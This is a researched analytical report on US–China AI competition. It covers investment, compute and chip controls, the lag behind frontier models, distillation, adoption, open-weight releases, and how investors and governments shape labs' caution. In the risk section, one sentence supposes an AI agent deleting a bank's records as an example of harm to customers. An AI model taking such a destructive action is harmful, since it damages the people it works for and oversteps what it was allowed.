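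Strategic Computing had three showcase projects: a driverless vehicle for the army, an assistant for air force pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. By the mid-1980s the vehicle could follow roads slowly, but it struggled with shadows and rough ground. DARPA cut back the more ambitious AI work later in the decade and shifted money towards faster parallel computers. The programme trained researchers and supported useful hardware, but it did not produce the general machine intelligence its promoters had promised.

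Japan's programme met several of its technical targets but missed its larger goal. It built working parallel computers for logic programs, but few customers wanted them, because ordinary workstations were improving quickly and ran more software. In 1992 the ministry offered the programme's software to anyone free of charge. Private investors did not choose much better, as many backed American makers of specialised AI computers, a market that collapsed in the late 1980s for much the same reason.

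Neither programme reached the point of deploying a dangerous general system, so they are little evidence of how much risk their sponsors would have accepted. Some computer scientists did object in 1984 that Strategic Computing would put unreliable software in charge of weapons. The race was also less hostile than today's, since Japan was an American ally and most of the fear concerned trade. In 1983 neither side had a product that hundreds of millions of people already used, so a government that doubted the other's claims had good reason to wait for evidence. Claims about AI are now much easier to test, although a government still cannot see a rival's unreleased models.

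### How far the analogies can go

People tend to choose the case that suits them. Supporters of a crash programme cite the Manhattan Project, while critics of state planning cite the Fifth Generation project. Both groups overlook counterexamples. Germany's wartime nuclear project was also public but produced no bomb, and the publicly funded Human Genome Project finished early. A fair estimate of how often public or private programmes succeed would need many more cases, including obscure failures that historians have had little reason to study.

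The Manhattan Project shows that removing investors does not necessarily remove the pressure to continue. Celera and the public Human Genome Project announced their drafts on the same day, which shows that a public programme is not necessarily slower than a private one. Neither example shows how strongly private investment or public control would affect the development of AI.

None of the earlier technologies could do much of the work of improving itself, either. Scientists and engineers had to design better bombs and sequencing machines. If AI models take over much of AI research, a small lead could grow in a way that it could not in 1945 or 2000, and a rival might have less time to catch up by copying.

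## Pace: whether private capital speeds up development

The United States leads the world in private AI investment, with $285.9 billion in Stanford University's latest annual count, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). It also has the most capable models. The investment could explain the better models, since money buys compute, compute lets researchers run more experiments, and experiments lead to better models. Each step is plausible, but the later ones depend less directly on money.

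### From money to compute to models

In the United States, companies can turn money into compute almost directly. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of these companies pay for it largely out of profits. The labs that depend on investors use much less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together use fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on one of Nvidia's chips), out of about 16 million operating worldwide.

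In China the same money buys less, because US law keeps the best chips off the open market.

Whether private capital speeds up development depends partly on how a lab divides its compute between research, training and paying customers. Justin Lin, technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American companies were putting "massive compute into next-gen research" while Chinese labs were "relatively stretched thin" (Liu, *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*). Money also affects who runs the experiments. The China analyst Dan Wang argues in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, 2026) that high pay and plentiful compute attract researchers, including many from China, to American labs.

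More compute does not reliably produce a better model, though. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the arithmetic operations used to train three models, and the models' scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
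| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

xAI used nearly eight times as much compute as OpenAI and got a lower score. It used about 120 times as much as Moonshot and scored only about two points higher. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and Moonshot had four more months to learn from others. Even so, the errors would have to be enormous for capability to be proportional to spending.

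Google DeepMind has given the most direct testimony that spending matters. In October 2026 it credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. It reported no significant speed-up from AI doing its own development work. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The statements are hard to reconcile unless AI's contribution grew quickly during the autumn. Google's money comes mainly from advertising, so its experience is better evidence for the value of spending than of outside investors.

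### How many months behind?

Wang estimates that Chinese labs are six to nine months behind American ones, while Graylin estimates two to three months. Neither explains how they reached their estimate, but other researchers have measured similar gaps.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between an open-weight model's release and that of the first publicly available proprietary model that scored at least as well. For example, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the developer yaroslavvb, uses the same method with a different index from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person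 would take. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Chinese and American frontier labs | 6–9 months |
| Graylin | Chinese and American frontier models | 2–3 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
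| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, by task length | 4.4 months |
| yaroslavvb | Open-weight and closed models, mid-2026 | 2–3.5 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so comparing open-weight with closed models is a reasonable, though inexact, guide to how China compares with the United States.

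Much of the disagreement comes from when the gap is measured. A model falls a day further behind every day until its successor appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. If a lab always releases its models two months behind the frontier and takes six months to produce each new one, its lag grows from two months to eight before the next release, and averages five. Graylin's estimate fits the start of that cycle and Wang's fits the end. Epoch's seven-month average also covers a period when the gap was as wide as 14 months.

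Comparisons between models also depend on the choice of tests. Public questions can leak into training data, and labs can tune their models to them, which probably explains why open-weight models do worse on private tests. Labs can also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's July announcement, but ranked lower on Artificial Analysis's index.

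The same gap in points can also correspond to different numbers of months. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been about 8 points, or four months, behind the frontier since January. It also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Progress at the frontier has presumably sped up, which can leave a follower fewer months behind even though the difference in ability has not shrunk. The 2.7% gap reported in Caixin Global's headline is even harder to convert into time, because the last few percentage points on a test can be the slowest to gain.

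All the measured estimates depend on public releases, but Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The gap between private models could therefore be larger or smaller, depending on which country's labs wait longer to release. The best public Chinese models are probably two to three months behind when they appear, around five months behind on average, and further behind on unfamiliar tasks.

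The trend is some evidence against the view that private capital makes American labs improve faster. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but the trends may well not hold, because followers have less left to copy as they get closer. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said in January that the gap between Chinese and American models "may be widening", according to Liu.

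### Seven times the compute, or twenty-five?

Wang says the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, again without giving a method. Estimates of chip production give a much larger ratio. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) conclude that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much compute as Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. They multiply the number of chips each company makes by the chips' performance. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as China.

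These numbers are compatible, because Wang's figure covers the compute each country already has. Chinese companies still use foreign chips from earlier years, and they smuggle chips in or rent them abroad. But the production figures suggest that the gap will widen. If the United States doubled its stock of compute in a year and China added one twenty-fifth as much, the ratio between their stocks would rise from seven to about eleven.

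A country's total compute also differs from what one lab can use. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which assumed a fivefold American lead, put Google at about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI at 5–10%, DeepSeek at barely 1% and China as a whole at about 15%. On these figures, if Beijing had pooled two-thirds of China's share, a single Chinese project could have matched OpenAI.

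So far China's large sites are much smaller than America's. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus is one of the largest in China, but has about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than one would expect from these ratios. If a leading lab's compute grows fourfold each year, a rival with a seventh as much would be about 17 months behind in compute, which is several times the usual lag in capability. Chinese labs must be making up most of the difference in other ways.

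### Chip controls in Washington and Beijing

US export controls are the main rival explanation for the shortage of compute in China. They can't have started the American lead, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before Washington announced its first broad controls on AI chips. OpenAI trained the model on computers supplied by Microsoft, its largest investor. The controls have mattered more since then, as labs have come to need far more chips.

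The US has loosened some controls on chip exports and reaffirmed others. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a January 2026 rule under which officials review applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse them. But guidance in May from BIS (2026), the agency that administers the controls, confirmed that exporters generally still need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate.

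Chinese labs could avoid importing chips by renting time in foreign data centres. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that closing this gap in export controls would depend on technically reliable enforcement and on how the government defined the export of a service. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

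The rule is too recent to explain any of the gaps in the table, but it could widen future ones. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. In the earlier example, a twelve-month cycle would raise the average lag from five months to eight, even if each new model were still two months behind on release.

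Beijing has also kept chips from its own labs. When Washington allowed H200 sales, the Chinese government limited imports to favour domestic chipmakers, according to Brookings. Reuters reported early in 2026 that DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had received conditional approval to buy some H200s. A few months later, Graylin cited remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that Nvidia had not yet sold any to China.

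Chips are the clearest case of state direction slowing Chinese AI development. Chinese labs have strongly preferred foreign chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, developers trained more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least in rated performance.

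The policy may still make sense for Beijing. A guaranteed market gives Huawei money and experience, and Washington could cut off Nvidia's chips again at any time. But Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. If so, the labs will be at a disadvantage for many generations of models before they benefit much.

Graylin argues that controls have failed, because the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening them. That shows the controls did not stop Chinese labs from catching up, but not what would have happened without them. With more chips, they might have caught up sooner, or they might have put less effort into efficiency.

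### How to keep up with less money

Chinese labs have found several ways to get more from each chip. One is a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a model at a time. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). Another is quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 8 cuts the memory needed for a model of that size from about 470 gigabytes to 235.

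DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, almost four months after GPT-5, used sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only some of the earlier text. Brookings reports that V3.2 nearly matched GPT-5 on complex reasoning and on tasks that require a model to act by itself. On Epoch's broader index, it scored about five points lower. Efficiency kept DeepSeek close to GPT-5 but did not fully make up for its shortage of compute.

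Such methods spread quickly because Chinese labs publish them. *Two Loops* (2026), from a US congressional commission on China (USCC), finds that this openness speeds up work across Chinese labs. American labs can read the same papers and apply the methods to more chips, so efficiency helps Chinese labs stay close more than it helps them get ahead.

A follower also runs fewer failed experiments. If a leader tests ten ideas and its finished product reveals which one worked, a rival may need to test only that one.

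The most disputed shortcut is distillation, in which a lab sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Anthropic wants the government to disrupt the practice and tighten chip controls, though it would benefit commercially from both.

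Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one of several factors. Brookings agrees, because distillation has limits and American AI leaders have recognised genuine innovations in Chinese technical reports. Graylin says that most labs distil one another's models, and that Chinese labs are easier to catch. American companies can monitor how customers use their closed models, but anyone can run a Chinese open-weight model privately.

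A direct test of distillation's effect would compare two versions of a Chinese model, one trained with American models' outputs and one without, but Chinese labs have little reason to publish such a result. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days after the release of the Claude model it matched. That is probably long enough to use Claude's answers in the last stages of training, but too short to build a large model around them. Moonshot could also have used outputs from older American models. Distillation probably accounts for part of the catching up, but the official's claim that it is the main reason seems too strong.

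### Money that leaves and money that stays too long

Investors can stop funding a lab within months. Its existing models would keep working, but it would have to delay the next generation unless it had large reserves, as Anthropic does. Chinese start-ups seemed more vulnerable to losing funding at the start of 2026, when Liu reported that a shortage of investors was pushing them to go public early. DeepSeek's later funding rounds suggest that raising private money has become easier, at least for the best-known labs.

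Revenue is a steadier source of funding. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because AI revenue attracts further investment. That favours American labs, which charge more for their models and earn far more from them.

State funding can continue when investors lose confidence, but officials may also keep funding things that nobody needs. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026) finds that China's rapid construction of data centres led to overbuilding, low use and cancelled projects. Beijing responded by tightening approvals, setting minimum usage levels and exploring a national cloud to share the capacity. China had idle data centres while its best labs were short of compute, probably because much of the capacity was in the wrong places or used unsuitable chips.

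American companies could overbuild too, and their investors might be slow to notice. But the premium Anthropic paid for short-notice compute suggests that the industry had not overbuilt by the autumn of 2026. Beijing's response shows that a government can correct its mistakes, although in this case it had already spent the money.

### How much of the lead comes from private money

Public spending is unlikely to explain the American lead. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (May 2025) concluded that Chinese governments probably spent more on AI than American ones, while American private investment was far larger than China's.

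Private money is not enough to reach the frontier, though. Amazon has far more of it than Moonshot, but Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out on 1 December. Raschka puts it about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have given Ergo only a small share of its compute. The money also does not have to come from investors, since Google DeepMind competes at the frontier using its parent's profits. Capital markets matter more for the number of American frontier labs, because OpenAI and Anthropic could not have grown so large without them.

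Lifting every restriction on chips would narrow the compute gap but probably not close it. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026, according to Brookings, while ByteDance planned about $23 billion in capital expenditure. Nobody knows how much more Chinese companies would spend if they could buy any chip they wanted. Doubling their compute would reduce a sevenfold American advantage to 3.5 times, and tripling it would reduce the advantage to about 2.3 times.

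If compute grows fourfold a year, the 17-month lag would shrink to about 11 months in the first case and seven in the second. Lack of money would then account for about two-fifths to two-thirds of the compute lag, and chip restrictions for the rest. Applying those shares to an average capability gap of five months attributes two or three months to private money. This is probably an overestimate, because it leaves out the American head start and differences in regulation and research culture.

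Private capital probably affects the overall pace of AI more than it affects the gap between American and Chinese labs. Chinese labs learn from American models, so American companies and investors pay for some of the progress in both countries. If American investment halved, Chinese labs would probably slow down too, and the gap might hardly change.

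## Priorities: general intelligence, adoption and open models

Money affects what labs build as well as how fast they build it. Investors profit from AI only if the companies they own can charge for it. A government can gain when factories, hospitals and offices become more productive, even if the company that made the software earns almost nothing. This helps explain why American capital markets reward a bet on general capability while Chinese policy rewards widespread use.

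### What investors can charge for

Eddie Wu, an executive at the Chinese company Alibaba, made one of the plainest statements of the investors' case in early 2025. He argued that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of world output, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. World output is about $115 trillion a year, so wages would be roughly $57 trillion. If AI did a tenth of that work at a tenth of the price, its sellers would take in about $570 billion a year, more than eight times Anthropic's current rate of sales.

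Specialised AI offers investors much less. USCC cites a Guangdong factory where cameras and AI improved quality inspection and saved a little over 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. A supplier that kept half of such savings would need nearly a million factories to match Anthropic's revenue.

Investors also had reason to think that money would bring general capability closer. Researchers had found that a model's performance improves predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute, a pattern known as scaling laws. A lab could therefore ask for a specific sum and say roughly how much improvement it would buy. Because investors can lose only what they put in, a fund can invest the same amount in each of twenty such labs, see nineteen fail and still make money if the last one returns thirty times the fund's investment in it.

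Chinese industrial policy tends to benefit users more than shareholders. Companies in favoured sectors compete so hard that prices and profits fall, which helps adoption. Total profits in the electric-vehicle industry dropped by a third between 2017 and 2024, according to CSIS. Asia Global Institute's *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage* (2026) presents the law professor Angela Zhang's argument that overproduction makes robots, drones and electric cars cheap enough to spread quickly, and that each of them then collects data for training better AI.

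Beijing has its own reasons to want AI widely adopted, including slowing growth and an ageing workforce. The targets in its AI Plus plan reflect these reasons but are narrower than American Affairs' summary suggests. The State Council (2025) set no numerical target for integrating AI into the six areas it listed. The targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 apply to the use of AI agents and "new generation smart terminal devices". That category includes phones, computers, cars, robots and home appliances, so officials could meet much of the target by counting new phones.

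### Is Beijing seeking AGI?

Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that AGI has moved from a distant research interest to an explicit goal of the Chinese state. The national AI plan of 2017 listed general AI models and theory among its research aims. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI. The city introduced measures in 2023 to pool compute and explore "new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai started its own AGI programme in April 2025. Johnson interprets the AI Plus plan as making general AI a benchmark of national modernisation.

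He accepts that Beijing wants adoption. In his account, adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, breakthroughs give the state control over a core technology, and each makes the other easier. Officials' interest in using AI in factories therefore doesn't show that they are indifferent to AGI.

Against this, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in September 2025 that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target and wanted AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports. They also reported that most influential policy advisers in China doubted AGI was imminent and considered current methods a promising but probably inadequate step towards it.

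ChinaTalk staged the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and judged the sceptic's case stronger. Some of the sceptic's best evidence comes from a funding round in which the industry ministry included AGI. The ministry described projects to build data centres with just 1,024 AI chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. It also grouped AGI with the metaverse. Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow, told a congressional committee in April that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

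The texts support the sceptics on AI Plus. Its section on models lists better theory, new architectures and more efficient training as goals, but doesn't mention AGI. Johnson's argument depends on treating "intelligent agents" as a form of AGI, but an agent is just software that carries out tasks with some independence, such as a program that books train tickets.

The five-year plan of March 2026, published after Johnson wrote, is better evidence for his case. It encourages developers to explore paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the ambiguous term that the Politburo had used in 2023. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the writer Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), translates the term as "general-purpose AI". The translator of Zhu's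 *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* made the same choice, because Chinese writers usually use the term to mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human thought.

Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, translates the term as AGI. She points out that the plan's next sentence uses a different term for general-purpose large models, so the planners apparently meant something else by this one. That seems right, though it doesn't show that they meant human-level intelligence. The translation also doesn't show how much they want AGI. The plan gives no date, budget or measure of progress for it, and Costigan notes that the government's work report for 2026 omitted it. Officials have numerical targets for AI devices and agents, but are merely permitted to explore AGI.

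Opinion in the party may be shifting. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. Some party theorists evidently think far more powerful AI is possible, but the warning doesn't show that the government has decided to build it. Public documents also can't rule out a secret military programme. A clearer sign of a change in policy would be the government pooling scarce chips for one lab's training run.

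### Robots as a route to AGI

Many Chinese scientists consider robots a way to reach AGI, though both sides of the dispute tend to treat them as an alternative to it. Qian describes a loop in which a model learns to predict how the physical world will respond, a robot acts on the prediction, and the result becomes training data for the next version of the model. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, has also described such a loop. Wu has argued that AI cannot improve itself indefinitely on a fixed stock of human writing.

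This theory suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips, and Qian suspects this is partly why it is popular. The theory also makes budgets hard to interpret, because a city that pays for a robot training centre may want to replace retiring workers, while the scientists who run the centre hope to build a general intelligence.

Researchers can also present other work under the official heading. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in September 2025 that its AI system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. It presented the research in terms of agents and the AI Plus targets, though an American lab might have called it a step towards recursive self-improvement. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers consider purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Beijing's priorities may therefore be a poor guide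 to the work of Chinese labs.

### Does China lead in adoption?

Surveys do not consistently put China ahead in using AI, even if its policy rewards use. Surveys of organisations and of individuals put different countries ahead, and CSIS cites another, by the consultancy McKinsey, that shows almost a tie.

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
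| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use among respondents | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The first survey is the best evidence for a Chinese lead, but "using" can mean a small trial. In the same survey, American organisations were slightly ahead in full implementation.

CSIS also takes the McKinsey survey as showing that people in Greater China are more likely than North Americans to use AI regularly for work (25% to 15%). North Americans were more likely to use it both at work and in private (42% to 31%). Each region's two figures add up exactly to its total, 56% for Greater China and 57% for North America, so the 25% and 15% are probably people who use AI *only* for work. If so, the survey shows almost no difference in use at work.

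By Microsoft's figures, the rate of use is much higher in the United States than in China, but China's larger population would give it about 150 million working-age users, compared with 58 million in the United States. The total might matter more to a company looking for customers or data, and the share to an economist studying productivity.

China's lead is much clearer in factories, but its fivefold advantage in robots overstates its lead in AI, because China has far more factory workers and many industrial robots repeat fixed movements without any AI model. Driverless taxis are a better example of its lead in AI. Zhang counts more than 20 Chinese cities with robotaxis, compared with six American cities that have allowed commercial services. She credits China's political system, which can change laws and approve local trials quickly once it decides that a sector matters.

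Office software is different because Chinese organisations have been slow to move their computing to the cloud, which is how most companies access large models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, cites Chinese estimates that put cloud use at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States.

China probably leads in putting AI into physical products, and the United States in the share of people who use it. The most recent of the three surveys is a year old, though, and use was growing quickly in both countries. None of them shows whose models people were using, so an American company that runs Alibaba's Qwen counts towards American adoption.

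### Why Chinese labs give models away

Publishing a model's weights lets competitors sell access to it without paying the lab that trained it. This costs a lab that is short of chips less than it seems, because the lab could not have served many of those customers itself. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, calls DeepSeek's open releases a commercial bet that also happens to serve the state's goals.

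The benefits of releasing open models are mostly indirect. Alibaba can sell cloud services to companies that build on Qwen. A little-known start-up can attract researchers, customers and investors. Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software, so a lab gives up less revenue at home.

A leaked account of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour meeting with DeepSeek's investors spread in July 2026. According to 智东西, he called open source a "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size. He isn't worried about others running its models, because small start-ups lack the money for frontier research and large companies find it hard to organise. He also thinks openness gives staff a sense of achievement, and he has said that keeping the team together is the one thing he can't compromise on.

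The political case for open models is that they make China less dependent on foreign technology and other countries more dependent on Chinese technology. The State Council wants universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and staff assessments. It also presents open AI as a way to help poorer countries, which may be sincere but also helps China diplomatically.

Foreign developers have adopted Chinese open models. According to the USCC, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in August 2025. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. Low prices also helped. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about $1.20 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index, cost $4.81.

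Download counts overstate influence, since one developer can download a model many times and never use it in a product. Downloads also bring in no money directly. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if its relations with China break down, so Beijing gains less leverage than it would from a service it could switch off. Beijing's influence would come mainly from foreign companies building their tools around Chinese models and wanting the next version.

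### Will shareholders close the models?

There is little sign so far that new investors are forcing Chinese labs to stop releasing open models, even though a listed company has to show its shareholders revenue and giving away its main product is an unusual way to earn it. MiniMax's share price doubled on its first day of trading in January 2026, when it was already known for releasing open models, and it released another open-weight model the following month. DeepSeek promised prospective investors that it would continue to publish its models, according to *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026), a report in a Hangzhou newspaper.

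Alibaba has been the most selective of the large Chinese developers about which models it opens. It released the weights of most of its Qwen models but not those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. A simple explanation is that Alibaba has a large cloud business and can earn more from a model that customers can't get elsewhere. A recent stock market listing can't explain the decision, because Alibaba had been listed for more than a decade. Other labs may make the same choice once they have enough chips to serve their own customers.

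The government could also restrict the open release of models. The Center for China Analysis's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, mentions reports that Beijing is considering export restrictions on advanced models. Xi Jinping has continued to endorse open source, but the government would have less reason to let rivals download China's best models if it came to see them as strategic assets.

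### How much do funders shape research?

American labs focus less exclusively on AGI than talk of a race suggests. Anthropic earns money by selling tools that businesses use now, and Google and OpenAI have released smaller open-weight models. Brookings notes that Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, and Tesla are widely regarded as world leaders in self-driving cars. General capability and practical products often go together, because a model that improves at many tasks is easier to sell to a wide range of customers.

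The leaked remarks make DeepSeek look more devoted to AGI than most American labs. Liang reportedly told investors that AGI was the company's only main line of work and that products were a by-product. He ruled out video generation, 3D models and a "super app". He also disagreed with scientists who think AGI needs a body or a model of the physical world. His plan starts with AI agents, followed by models that keep learning as they work, then AI that helps to develop better AI, and finally robots.

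Bloomberg had not confirmed that the remarks were authentic, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026). But they match what Liang had told investors earlier in the year. DeepSeek also reportedly paused its second funding round because the leak displeased him, which would be strange if the remarks were made up.

At that point DeepSeek hoped to raise at least 10 billion yuan. In October it raised more than ten times as much. Investors, some of them state-owned, competed to fund it even though they could have known that Liang did not intend to put revenue first. He had earlier complained that Chinese venture capitalists wanted quick returns. DeepSeek's research goal stayed the same, but its success seems to have changed what investors would accept.

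Liang's restraint about profit has limits, however. He considers it reasonable for DeepSeek to earn back the cost of its servers in about ten months. At that rate, a server that ran for four years would return nearly five times its price, though DeepSeek would also have to pay for research. Liang can ignore some commercial opportunities partly because the ones he takes are so profitable.

Labs with less bargaining power have to give their funders and customers more of what they want. Sun reports that Zhipu adapted its models to run on Huawei and Cambricon chips because large public contracts effectively require it. Zhipu's engineers could have spent that time improving the models. An American start-up that needs business customers faces a similar choice when those customers ask for cheaper or more reliable tools.

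## Risk: what investors and governments do to caution

Funders and customers influence how carefully a lab works as well as what it builds. Investors give a lab a reason to cut testing short if they want fast growth, or to test more if they fear lawsuits. Governments can also push a lab toward less testing or more. Anthropic is the best test of these pressures so far, because within five weeks in late 2026 it warned investors about catastrophe, sold them shares and delayed its next model.

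### Rivals, growth and compute bills

Competition has already weakened promises that American labs made about safety. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all made some kind of pledge to pause if their models came close to certain danger levels. All four have since diluted or dropped those pledges, according to the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own, but now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's rules also let it adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

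Conditional promises let the least careful lab set the standard. If three labs each promise to keep a rule only while the other two keep it, one defection releases the other two. Patient owners don't help much, because their lab can fear losing to the defector as much as any other.

Investors also put pressure on Anthropic to grow. The price they paid for its shares makes sense only if sales keep rising quickly, and Google can tie part of its funding for the company to revenue targets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepted that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse.

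Compute bills make it expensive to delay a release. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for compute for the twelve months after September 2026, or about $1.4 billion a week, whether or not it has a new model to sell. If a finished model would raise its sales by 20%, holding it back for six weeks of extra tests would cost about $1.6 billion in lost sales, at the third quarter's rate of revenue. Anthropic could easily afford that, because it is less than 1% of the cash the company expected to have after its listing, but a lab with small reserves might not be able to.

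### Lawsuits, insurers and recruits

AI labs have a much stronger commercial reason to prevent harm to their customers than harm to anyone else. If an AI agent deletes a bank's records, the bank can take its business elsewhere, but a hospital that never bought the model can't do that when criminals use it to attack the hospital. Trout finds that market forces are weakest for catastrophes that harm people who are not customers.

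Lawsuits could fill the gap, but damages have been small compared with the labs' budgets. The Future of Life Institute cites a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety. That is about 0.3% of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026. OpenAI and Google face wrongful-death claims over chatbots, and larger awards might change the companies' behaviour.

Some people want strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that the rule might not work and could hold back open-source AI. A lab that publishes its weights cannot control how others use them, so its liability would be open-ended.

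An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster can charge careless labs more, inspect them or refuse to cover them. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks this could make catastrophes less likely, but only if governments require labs to buy the right kind of cover. Otherwise insurers may underprice the risk to win customers, and a lab that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to be careful.

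Reputation influences AI companies partly through hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and admits that the approach works best for a leading lab and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

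Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring tactic but worries that candidates may exaggerate their interest in safety to fit in at Anthropic. His larger objection is that Anthropic's own standard is far too low, so a race towards it does not make up for a faster race to superintelligence.

Labs also share a reputation. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hurt the whole American nuclear industry, and a serious AI accident could similarly hurt every lab. Trout treats this as a collective-action problem, because a careless lab would bear only part of the damage it did to the industry.

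### What Anthropic told its investors

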